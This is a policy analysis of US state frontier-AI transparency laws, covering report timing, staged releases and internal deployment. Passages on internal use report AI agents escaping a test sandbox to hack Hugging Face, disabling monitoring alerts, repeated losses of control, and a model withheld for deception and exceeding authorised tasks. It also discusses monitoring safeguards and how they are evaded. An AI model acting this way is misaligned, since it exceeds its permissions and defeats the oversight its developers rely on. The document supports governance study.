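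These are good reasons not to require a report for every change, but weaker reasons to let each company decide which changes count. A report takes work and may reveal bad news, so a company has an incentive to decide that a change is too small to report. It usually leaves no public record of that decision, so outsiders can't check it. The company may also not know how much a model has changed if it chose not to test the model.

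Small updates can add up to a material change. Suppose a model completed 40% of the tasks in a cyberattack test at the time of its last report, and its developer treats a gain of 10 percentage points as material. Six updates then add 4 points each, bringing the score to 64%. The developer will never find a material change if it compares each version with the one before, but if it compares each version with the last one it reported on, the third update, at 52%, requires a new report.

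### Cumulative triggers and regular updates

The example suggests that the simplest improvement is to measure every change from the last published report. Meta already does this for computing. Extending the rule to capabilities and safeguards would matter more, because a little well-chosen training can have a large effect and removing a filter takes no training.

Cumulative comparisons are difficult because developers also change their tests. Between April and August 2025, OpenAI expanded its simulated-network hacking test from two scenarios to five and revised its set of hacking challenges, so scores from April can't be compared directly with scores from August. To make the comparison, the developer would have to run the last reported version on the new tests too. This adds some cost but should be feasible if the company still has the old model.

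Updating reports on a regular schedule would avoid arguments about whether any one change to a model was substantial. It would also cover silent changes that the company had never classed as releases. OpenAI has promised to decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it won't do so if capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is "similarly safe or safer", or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The framework doesn't cover what happens to the old report if the new model is late. xAI promises to do a yearly assessment and document the results, but doesn't promise to publish them.

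A fixed interval would be too slow on its own, since a model could become much more dangerous the day after an update. It would work better as a backstop to a cumulative trigger. Developers could also keep a public log with a line or two for each change to a deployed model, including those they considered too small to report. A log would take little effort to keep, and it would give outsiders a record of decisions they currently can't see.

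California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to make any of this compulsory, but New York could perhaps act sooner. Once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, the state's Department of Financial Services could try to set a cumulative test by rulemaking. Developers are likely to publish one report for California, New York and Illinois, so a definition adopted in New York could in practice determine when they report in all three states.

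## When the report must appear

Section 22757.12(c), as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a developer to publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new or substantially modified frontier model. Cooley finds the same rule in New York's amended law. A company can therefore publish the report when it opens the model to customers, without showing the report to anyone first, and no agency reviews or approves it.

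Some summaries say only that the report is due before deployment, which is half of the rule. Future of Privacy Forum does this for California's report, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* does it for New York's. The difference is small in practice, because a report published one minute before deployment would satisfy either version. Neither version guarantees that readers will have time to read the report before the model is released.

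The statute doesn't define "concurrently" and has no grace period. If a developer releases a model at 9 a.m. and publishes the report at 5 p.m., the report is late on an ordinary reading, though a court might treat a few hours as trivial when it sets a penalty.

The deadline affects when a large developer must finish its testing. The report has to include the results of the developer's risk assessments, and the developer's framework must describe how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy. A company whose framework calls for tests before release therefore can't publish a placeholder report and promise the results later.

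The statute requires the report to give the model's release date, but not the report's own publication date. A report published three weeks late could therefore contain every required item without showing that it was late.

### Previews, trusted partners and outside testers

Companies now often release a model in stages, so the deadline depends on which stage counts as deployment. The definition in section 22757.11(e), as reproduced by Counsel Stack, sets no minimum audience and excludes only access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model.

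Testing by an outside laboratory or a government team clearly falls within the exception, and general release clearly counts as deployment. A preview for selected customers should also count as deployment, even if the developer calls it a beta or an experiment, because a bank that writes software with a preview model is putting it to practical use.

OpenAI, for example, reported on GPT-5.6 at the preview stage. On 26 June 2026 it opened a limited preview of three models, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna, and published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). According to the card, the US government had asked OpenAI to start with a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI had told the government who they were. The company's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), promised general availability in the coming weeks. The full *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July,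 13 days after the preview card.

People outside the partner group could therefore read about the models' risks before they had access. SB 53 probably didn't require the second card, since OpenAI had already deployed the models and reported on them, but it would have if OpenAI had substantially modified the models in between.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is a harder case because Google released it in stages. Google announced the model on 28 October 2026 but at first gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders through its Fairwind Program (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). It said it would gather feedback and adjust the model's guardrails before a broad release. On 10 November, 13 days after the announcement, it opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

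Google could argue that the Fairwind stage was mainly for developing and evaluating Carbon, so no report was due until November. Gathering feedback and adjusting guardrails fits that description. But the first users were professionals who defend computer systems, and they presumably used Carbon for that work. Companies collect feedback from nearly every preview, so if feedback were enough, the exception would cover most previews. Reading the exception narrowly, so that access for real work counts as deployment, seems closer to the words "primary purpose". However, the statute has no rule for weighing two purposes against each other, and a court could reasonably disagree.

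Under the narrower reading, the public gets a report when the first outside partners start work. For Carbon, that would have been nearly two weeks before general release. Under the reading Google may hold, the public gets no advance notice.

### Late documents in 2025

Before the state laws, companies sometimes published their safety documents weeks after releasing a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had still not published a model card, although it had promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". If the spokesperson was right, the delay was in publishing, and Google already had results it could have summarised.

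The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google had deferred the details to a fuller technical report. A later version of the card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), said this report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. The fuller report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, 84 days after the model's first release.

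xAI took longer over its first document. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is from 20 August, 42 days later.

Google's practice of waiting for general availability would be risky under SB 53. The public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, so a similar release of a frontier model today would be a deployment, and the report would be due that day.

### Release and report dates in 2026

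The table compares dates for releases since SB 53 took effect, with separate rows where a company opened access to a model in stages. Google's card dates come from Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*.

| Release in 2026 | Access opened | Report date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 19 February | None |
| GPT-5.6, limited preview | 26 June | 26 June | None |
| GPT-5.6, general release | July | 26 June (preview card), 9 July (full card) | None for the preview card |
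| GPT-5.6, August versions | 6 August | 6 August | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon, selected partners | On or soon after 30 September | 13 October | Up to 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon, wider release | 13 October | 13 October | None |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, selected defenders | Week of 28 October | Not on Google's list by 5 November | About a week or more, unless published elsewhere |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, general release | 10 November | Unclear | Unclear |
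| Claude Fable 5.2 | Week to 12 November | By 12 November | Under a week |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI reported on time at every stage for which both dates are known. The dates for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are less exact, but *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, covered the release on 12 November and already linked to a review of the system card.

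Whether Google published on time depends on how one treats the limited release. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September, and approved cybersecurity partners in the Fairwind Program got it first. Google published its documents with the wider release on 13 October. They included the model card, a safety post titled *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), and the much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), which has a section on the Fairwind Program. If giving Fairwind partners access was deployment, these documents were up to 13 days late, unless Google had published an earlier version of the card.

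Franzen noted on 28 October that Google had not yet released a technical report for Carbon. Google DeepMind's list still had no entry for Carbon on 5 November, about a week after the first defenders were due to get the model. This doesn't prove that Google broke the law, because Google may have published a report elsewhere, the evaluation exception may apply, and Google has not said whether Carbon took more than 10^26 operations to train. The same threshold question applies to the next model, which *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on 18 November.

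The long public delays of 2025 don't recur in the rows with known dates, but SB 53 probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Google's list dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to 18 November 2025, the day the model launched and six weeks before the law took effect. Governor Newsom had already signed the law by then, so Google may have been preparing for it, but public criticism of the Gemini 2.5 Pro delay may have mattered as much. The table also has no release from xAI, which had the longer wait for a first card in 2025.

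### Later versions of a report

Companies can revise a model card after publishing it, which makes lateness harder to check. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that the company may update its cards, for example to add new evaluations. Google's list of model cards has one column for the "published or updated" date, so a new date replaces the old one. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows 27 June 2025, more than two months after the card first appeared. Someone who relied on the list alone would miscalculate the gap between that model's release and its card, and could do the same for any other card Google has revised.

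OpenAI handled its August update to GPT-5.6 more clearly. It published a separate card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), on the day it put the new versions into ChatGPT. Because some users of its coding and work products still had the older versions, the card labels the two sets "July" and "August", so readers can tell which tests belong to which version.

SB 53 makes large developers publish material changes to their frameworks, but it has no such rule for transparency reports. A company can correct a report without listing the changes and take down the original. The ban on misleading statements gives some protection, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it is unclear whether a company must correct a statement that later turns out to be wrong. Requiring a publication date and a short list of changes on every report would take almost no effort.

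### Arguments over earlier disclosure

Advocates of advance disclosure say that a same-day report comes too late to inform the company's decision to release. Outsiders who find a serious gap in the testing can then only ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model. That may still work if the model runs on the developer's own computers, but it fails for an open-weight model, because thousands of people may have copied it before anyone has finished reading the report.

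Earlier disclosure would also let outsiders check a company's claims in time for launch. A contribution to Mowshowitz's newsletter, about Google's Gemini 3 documents, argues that known outside testers should be able to confirm the basic facts at release, even if their detailed reports take longer. They could do that only if the developer showed them its claims beforehand.

The launch of GPT-5.6 suggests that early information can change a release. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, the government asked for a limited start, and OpenAI agreed. Google also said it was taking part in the government's voluntary pre-release testing with Carbon, according to TrustList's product listing, *Gemini 4 Carbon*. But the public learns little from this process. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework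 for evaluating frontier models in August 2026 and decided not to publish it.

Opponents of a mandatory wait object first to the delay. A 30-day notice period would have more than doubled the time between the first and second stages of both Argon and Carbon. Delay can harm safety as well as business, since a model that finds software flaws is useful to the people who repair them. Opponents also worry about leaks, because a public report issued weeks early would reveal to competitors what a company was about to launch, and a confidential one might leak from the agency that held it.

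Good evidence supports the objection about last-minute changes. OpenAI said it had spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards and strengthening the safeguards. Google expected to change Carbon's guardrails between its two stages. An early report on either model could have been out of date by general release, and a rule that froze the model during the notice period would have blocked useful repairs.

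These objections apply differently to the two main designs. One is a public notice period, which requires the report to go online a fixed number of days before general release. With a two-week period, OpenAI's preview card would have been at most a day late if general release came on or after 9 July. Google would have had to publish its documents for Argon and Carbon at about the time the first partners got access, so the extra delay would have been small. A company that releases everything to everyone at once would be delayed by the full two weeks.

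The other design is a confidential early filing, roughly like the one in American merger law. Companies planning a large merger file with the federal antitrust agencies, usually wait 30 days before completing the deal, and publish none of the filing. An AI developer could similarly send a draft report to a state office, then publish the final version at release with a list of changes. Updates that only strengthened safeguards would not restart the waiting period. California's Office of Emergency Services would be an obvious recipient because it already receives confidential summaries about models used internally. Signatories of the EU's code of practice already send reports to a regulator on a separate timetable.

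Such a filing would address most of the worry about leaks and changes, but it would achieve little unless the recipient could act on it. The antitrust agencies can go to court to block a merger, but no California agency can block a model under SB 53, so an official who read an alarming draft could only question the company or try to persuade it to wait. The GPT-5.6 preview suggests that this has some value, though OpenAI might have been less willing to agree to a request from a small state office.

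### New York's dropped release ban

New York's original RAISE Act would have supplied the missing consequence by banning releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused in specified ways. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed that version on 19 December, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

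Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the negotiated changes in January in a bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repealed and replaced the whole article. The amendment became law in March, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the ban remained in the statute for about three months. A trace of it survives in the new law's statement of intent, in a sentence that says collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in deployment but doesn't forbid anything.

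Under the ban, each developer would have judged for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, with no approval process, and the attorney general could have challenged the decision afterwards. MultiState notes that the attorney general could also have seen the company's unredacted safety protocol. But without a report on each model at release, the state might have known a company's general plan for handling danger and still not known what the company had found in the model it was about to sell.

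Supporters of a ban can argue that it gives test results legal weight. Under present laws, a company could accurately report that a model is very dangerous and release the model the same day without breaking the reporting rule. The main difficulty is the word "unreasonable", because experts disagree about how likely a given model is to help someone build a weapon, and a developer would have to guess how a court would later view the evidence. A ban could also make reports less candid, because a company's own account of the risks would become evidence against it.

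New York could still partly return to its earlier approach through the Department of Financial Services' rulemaking power. A rule requiring earlier publication might conflict with the words "before or concurrently". A rule requiring a confidential filing before release looks easier to defend, because it would not change the public deadline. Restoring the ban would require a new law.

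## Internal use before release

A company can train a frontier model and use it internally for any length of time without publishing a report, because only giving a third party access counts as deployment. This is true regardless of how capable the model is or how many employees use it.

A model can do harm before any customer sees it. Employees may let it write the company's code, run experiments or help train its successor. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned model used this way could plant security flaws in code or corrupt the next model's training data.

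On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

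If OpenAI had released the model, and training had taken more than 10^26 operations, the company would have had to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Because it held the model back, it owed the public no report, even if its staff kept using it. Outsiders may therefore learn least about the models with the worst results. But a duty to publish every bad result might make companies less willing to hold back models that fail their tests, which is what most supporters of the law would want them to do.

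On 6 October OpenAI publicly posted 722 manuscripts of the other model's mathematics, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, then withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Publishing a model's output doesn't make the model itself available, so this wasn't deployment. The manuscripts gave outsiders strong evidence of the model's mathematical ability, but OpenAI did not have to publish anything about the model's abilities in biology or hacking.

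### The framework and the confidential summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) regulates internal use, mostly out of public view. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The public can therefore read about a company's general procedure, but not what the company found when it applied the procedure to a particular model.

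The Act doesn't define "extensively". Twenty researchers who let a model change the training code all day may create more risk than 2,000 employees who use it to draft emails, but a company could reasonably decide that only the second case is extensive.

Large developers send the results to the California Office of Emergency Services in confidential summaries every three months. A developer can instead choose "another reasonable schedule" and tell the office in writing. The office doesn't have to approve the schedule, though the attorney general could seek a penalty if a company failed to send a compliant summary. At the current pace of development, a company could use a model internally and replace it within one three-month reporting period. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

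The Act also leaves much to the company by requiring a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that assessed nothing would have nothing to summarise, although it might be in breach of its own framework. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes development and storage, but the summary requirement doesn't mention them. A company testing a half-trained model could therefore argue that the test was development and leave it out of the summary.

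The office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from public records requests. The Act lets the office and the attorney general pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries. The office's anonymised annual account covers only incidents. The legislature justified the secrecy by finding that disclosing such information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The ban on misleading statements appears to cover the summaries, since it isn't limited to public statements, but few people could notice a breach.

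New York's law will work much the same way from January 2027. Charnock and colleagues cite provisions that require developers to cover internal use in their frameworks and provide confidential summaries every quarter. They treat the Department of Financial Services as New York's counterpart to the California office.

Illinois also requires a public report only if a third party has access to the model, so a company doesn't have to publish one for a model it uses only internally. From 2028, however, the state's annual audits could let an outsider examine how a company manages internal use.

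### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November. OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

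OpenAI hadn't released the models, so SB 53 required no transparency report. The state said the attack didn't meet the threshold for a confidential incident report either, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
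- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The attack caused no reported death or injury and no reported loss near $1 billion, so the first three categories don't apply. In 2025, legislators had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

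The last category doesn't require injury, so it was the most likely to apply. Escaping from a test environment subverts a developer's controls, but an agent can do it by exploiting a software flaw without deceiving anyone. The category also excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exclusion might not have helped OpenAI, because a test of hacking skill isn't obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's best argument was probably that the attack did not demonstrate a materially greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. That is disputable, because hundreds of agents had attacked another company without OpenAI noticing.

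A later discovery fits the definition better. According to Boone's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Even if agents did this by deception outside a test, OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the behavior materially increased catastrophic risk. The public can't tell whether the company filed an incident report, because such reports are confidential.

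Pho reports that Senator Wiener criticized Governor Newsom for not signing the original bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required safety protocols before training began, so they would have covered experimental models as well as released ones. SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack, because the state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and a company can also neglect protocols that the law requires. However, the bill's auditors might have caught the problem.

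The state would have learned more under a broader definition of an incident, but the public would still have had to wait for the annual anonymised account. OpenAI's voluntary announcement gave the public more information than the incident-reporting rule would have, even if the rule had applied.

### OpenAI's proposed amendments

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the Act.

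OpenAI wanted the Act to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, to stop models from circumventing a company's internal controls.

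The first proposal closely fits the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" would allow action before anyone suffered harm. But an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any confidential information might fall outside it. As Constantin describes them, the proposals are about monitoring and security and don't include a public report on models in internal use, so they would leave the release trigger as it is.

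### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The title page of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair competition law prohibits unlawful business practices, so the state can base a claim on a breach of another statute. But the case doesn't depend on SB 53 having covered the attack.

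Some of the allegations resemble violations of SB 53. California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about its safeguards and of not complying with its own policies, and SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The older laws offer stronger remedies. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. SB 53 says its duties add to those under other laws, so the state did not have to choose between them.

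The complaint suggests that the state still knows little about what happens inside OpenAI. The company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Its spokesperson told Boone that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, had worked constructively with the attorney general, and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

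### A proposal for reports on internal models

In a paper for a 2026 workshop on AI governance research, Charnock and colleagues set out what a report on internal models should contain. They point out that SB 53 requires summaries of internal-use assessments but doesn't specify what the summaries should include.

Their proposal covers any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure. This includes models that customers can also use. A public model that runs unattended on a company's training code can damage that code just as an unreleased one can, and a release report might not describe that use. The proposal has 15 questions in four categories.

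| Category | What developers would disclose | Main risk of disclosure | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the models relate to public ones and differ from them in areas such as hacking; scores on tests of AI research skill; their share of the computing used to run models internally | Revealing strategy to rivals, who may speed up in response | Delay publication or give only normalised figures |
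| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; the share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews | Revealing how the company works; bad publicity | Publish a general summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards; attempts to defeat them; results of misalignment tests | Helping attackers or the models themselves to avoid detection | Redact the public version and share details through secure channels |
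| Governance | Forbidden uses; staff rules; warning signs and planned responses; how the company reviews its practices; who has access | Exposing weak internal processes | Let outsiders review the processes confidentially |

Charnock and colleagues identify four questions as especially useful relative to the burden they impose: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training systems a human expert reviews. Only the last requires a number, which would make it the easiest to compare between companies. Charnock and colleagues suggest that this answer, unlike the others, might be better kept in private reports because it could reveal gaps in oversight.

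They prefer a separate periodic report to a section in each system card, since a report tied to releases could miss continuing work that didn't contribute to a particular model. Developers would report after any significant change in how they used internal models, or every 90 days, whichever came first. The public would receive a general version, redacted where necessary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would receive the details. For now, companies would decide what belonged in each version.

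The argument about cost is plausible but untested. Charnock and colleagues did not study the time, staff or money required. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process. After that, it could reuse test results, model cards and the confidential summaries it already sends to California. The savings depend on how detailed the summaries are, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the proposed tests are expensive and difficult to run reliably.

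### Objections to disclosure

Companies have good reason to protect some of this information. If a company disclosed a sudden increase in the computing devoted to internal models, competitors could infer that it was automating its research. They might race to do the same, which would harm safety as well as the company. Delaying or rounding the figures would reduce this problem but make a rapid change harder for readers to notice. A confidential report to a regulator looks like the better choice for these figures.

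The security objection is strongest for the details of monitoring software. Charnock and colleagues distinguish these details from alignment practices, the general methods a company uses to shape a model's behaviour. A company can usually describe those methods without exposing a weakness. Sharing the details of monitoring software privately can improve security. For example, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

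Internal use also has no clear starting point. A release happens on a particular day, but a developer may start using a model during training and then alter it repeatedly. Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by tying reports to the calendar and to changes in use. They don't define "significant change," and a company would have an incentive to call changes small, as it does with updates to released models. The 90-day limit would at least prevent it from putting off a report indefinitely.

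Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, offer one possible definition. They would require an update when a change invalidated the company's published safety case, its argument that the model is safe enough to use. The length of the update would depend on how much the risk had grown, so if it had grown little that quarter, a short statement that the safety case still held might be enough. Charnock and colleagues would also require an update for any new privileged task, even if the company thought its existing safety case covered it.

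Companies that avoid looking for problems because they don't want to disclose them are harder to deal with. Confidential reporting reduces the embarrassment, but a company may still worry about what a regulator will do with bad news. Outsiders also struggle to verify reports about models they can't use. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since their reports create a written record that others can use against them later. That record is useful only if the truth comes out. A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. By its own account, OpenAI would have had nothing to report about the Hugging Face attack until Hugging Face contacted it. A report on OpenAI's monitoring might still have helped an expert spot the weakness beforehand.

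### Existing reports on internal models

Some developers already publish part of this information. Anthropic published a general risk report in February 2026, and under its policy such reports will cover internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public models. In April it published a separate report on the alignment risks of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before wide internal use, and that staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from using it. Anthropic also disclosed the model's large advance in hacking ability before releasing the model.

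OpenAI has published an account of how it monitors its internal coding agents for misalignment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for a report covering February and March 2026. The report, published in May, was the first to compare the risks of internal deployment across companies. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and those agents may have run on models that METR had never seen.

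## Intended uses, restrictions and the other basic items

A frontier developer of any size must put seven items in its transparency report. Section 22757.12(c)(1), as reproduced by Public.Law, lists them:

- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it supports, such as text or audio, which the statute calls modalities
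- its intended uses
- any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on using it

Illinois has the same list, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

Most of these items take only a few words, and the statute sets no minimum level of detail for any of them. For example, a developer only has to provide a "mechanism" for communicating with it, and doesn't have to reply or pass messages to anyone who works on safety. Anthropic gives Claude users an email address for reporting safety problems and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), but a general enquiry form would apparently satisfy the law too.

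The statute doesn't define the release date. Google's log for programmers dates Gemini 4 Argon to 13 October 2026, when the model became generally available, but approved partners had access earlier. A company with a staged release could therefore choose the later date, which would make its report look punctual. Anthropic's summary table for Claude Sonnet 5.5 gives the release date only as "September 2026", which is too imprecise to check against a deadline on a particular day.

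Developers can also be vague about languages. Google DeepMind describes Gemma 4, a family of smaller open-weight models, as supporting over 140 languages. A Welsh speaker can't tell from that number whether Welsh is one of them. The statute's phrase "the languages supported" suggests a list, but a developer doesn't have to state how well the model works in each language or whether it tested the safeguards in any language other than English.

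### Gemini 4 Neon, item by item

Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, illustrates how the seven items apply to a real model. Google has not disclosed whether training Neon took more than 10^26 operations, so the law may not have required a report. PyTorchKR's *Google, Gemini 4 Neon 출시* (2026), from a Korean forum for AI programmers, and 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), from a Chinese news site, describe the launch in detail.

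| Item | Answer for Neon | Where it appears | How clear it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Google's own site | Announcement by Kavukcuoglu | Clear |
| Means of contact | To be checked in the model card or Google's help pages | – | Open |
| Release date | 18 November 2026 | Announcement by Kavukcuoglu | Clear |
| Languages | To be checked in the model card | – | Open |
| Output | Text, with no image or audio generation | 凤凰网 | Clear, but tells little about what the model can do |
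| Intended uses | Complex software engineering, knowledge work and scientific research | 凤凰网, PyTorchKR | "Knowledge work" is vague |
| Restrictions | Paid access for programmers, or a Google AI Pro or Ultra subscription | PyTorchKR | Covers who can get the model, not what they may do with it |

The release date is clear because Google opened Neon to programmers, businesses and subscribers on the day it announced the model. The model card's timing is also fairly clear. PyTorchKR cited the card on 19 November, so Google published it no later than the day after release.

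The launch coverage concentrated on prices and test scores, so the two open rows don't show that Google left anything out. They do show why it matters that the statute requires "a transparency report containing all" of the items. If a company spread its answers over an announcement, a pricing page and a help page, readers would have to assemble the report themselves. This would probably not comply, although a company is allowed to put all seven items in a longer document.

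The output row is accurate but could mislead a reader about the risks. According to 凤凰网, Neon can operate a computer, run code and search files. It does this by producing text that other software runs as commands, so a developer could enter "text" both for a chatbot and for an agent that works unattended on a company's servers. The statute doesn't require developers to list the tools a model can use or the inputs it accepts, which for Neon include images, video, audio and PDF files. Inputs matter for safety because an attacker can hide instructions for a model in a document it reads.

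Some of the most useful facts about Neon are outside the seven items. PyTorchKR, citing the card, reports that Google adapted Neon from Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful model, and that Neon's knowledge runs to March 2026. Knowing the parent model helps a reader judge whether tests of Carbon are relevant to Neon. It also helps determine whether the law covers Neon, because the operations used to train Carbon would probably count towards Neon's total.

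### Statements of intended use

The statute lets developers describe intended uses as broadly as they like, and "general-purpose assistant" would probably be enough. Of the three leading American developers, OpenAI comes closest to a description that broad. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra "for your hardest projects" and Sol for everyday work. That helps a customer choose between the two, but a hospital couldn't tell from it whether OpenAI intends either model to help with diagnosis.

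The tests in a system card can be a better guide to the uses a company expects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers an earlier model in the same line, has a health chapter that includes tests with simulated users in mental-health conversations, so OpenAI evidently expects people to bring such problems to its models. None of the card's first ten chapter titles mentions intended uses, languages or restrictions, so a reader would have to search the text for them.

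Google gives more detail in its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, recommending the model for applications that need agentic performance, advanced coding, an understanding of long or mixed-media inputs, or algorithm development. Coding and algorithm development are uses, but the other two are abilities that could serve almost any purpose. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind said it was giving more information about intended uses than in earlier cards, hoping to help developers build more responsibly.

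Google's guidance for programmers on the Gemini 4 models is mostly about price and task difficulty. According to PyTorchKR, Google advises starting new projects with the cheaper Hydrogen model and moving to Neon for complex tasks that Hydrogen can't handle but that don't need Carbon's extra checking. Google DeepMind (2026) gives a more specific description of a more specialised product, Gemini Robotics-ER 2, as a model for the reasoning that robots need, such as understanding space and time and detecting whether a task has succeeded.

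Anthropic names the most concrete tasks, describing Claude Sonnet 5.5 as strongest at well-defined everyday tasks, fixing bugs, and creating polished documents, slides and spreadsheets. The same table refers readers to Anthropic's usage policy for acceptable uses, so the tasks are recommendations, and customers may use the model for many other things.

None of these descriptions names a use for which the model is unsuitable, and the statute doesn't require one. Developers can't foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model, but they often know about particular weaknesses from their own tests. A warning such as "not reliable enough to check drug doses" would help a hospital more than a list of strengths. Such a warning may drive away customers, but it may also help the company argue that a customer who ignored it was responsible for the harm.

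### "Generally applicable" restrictions

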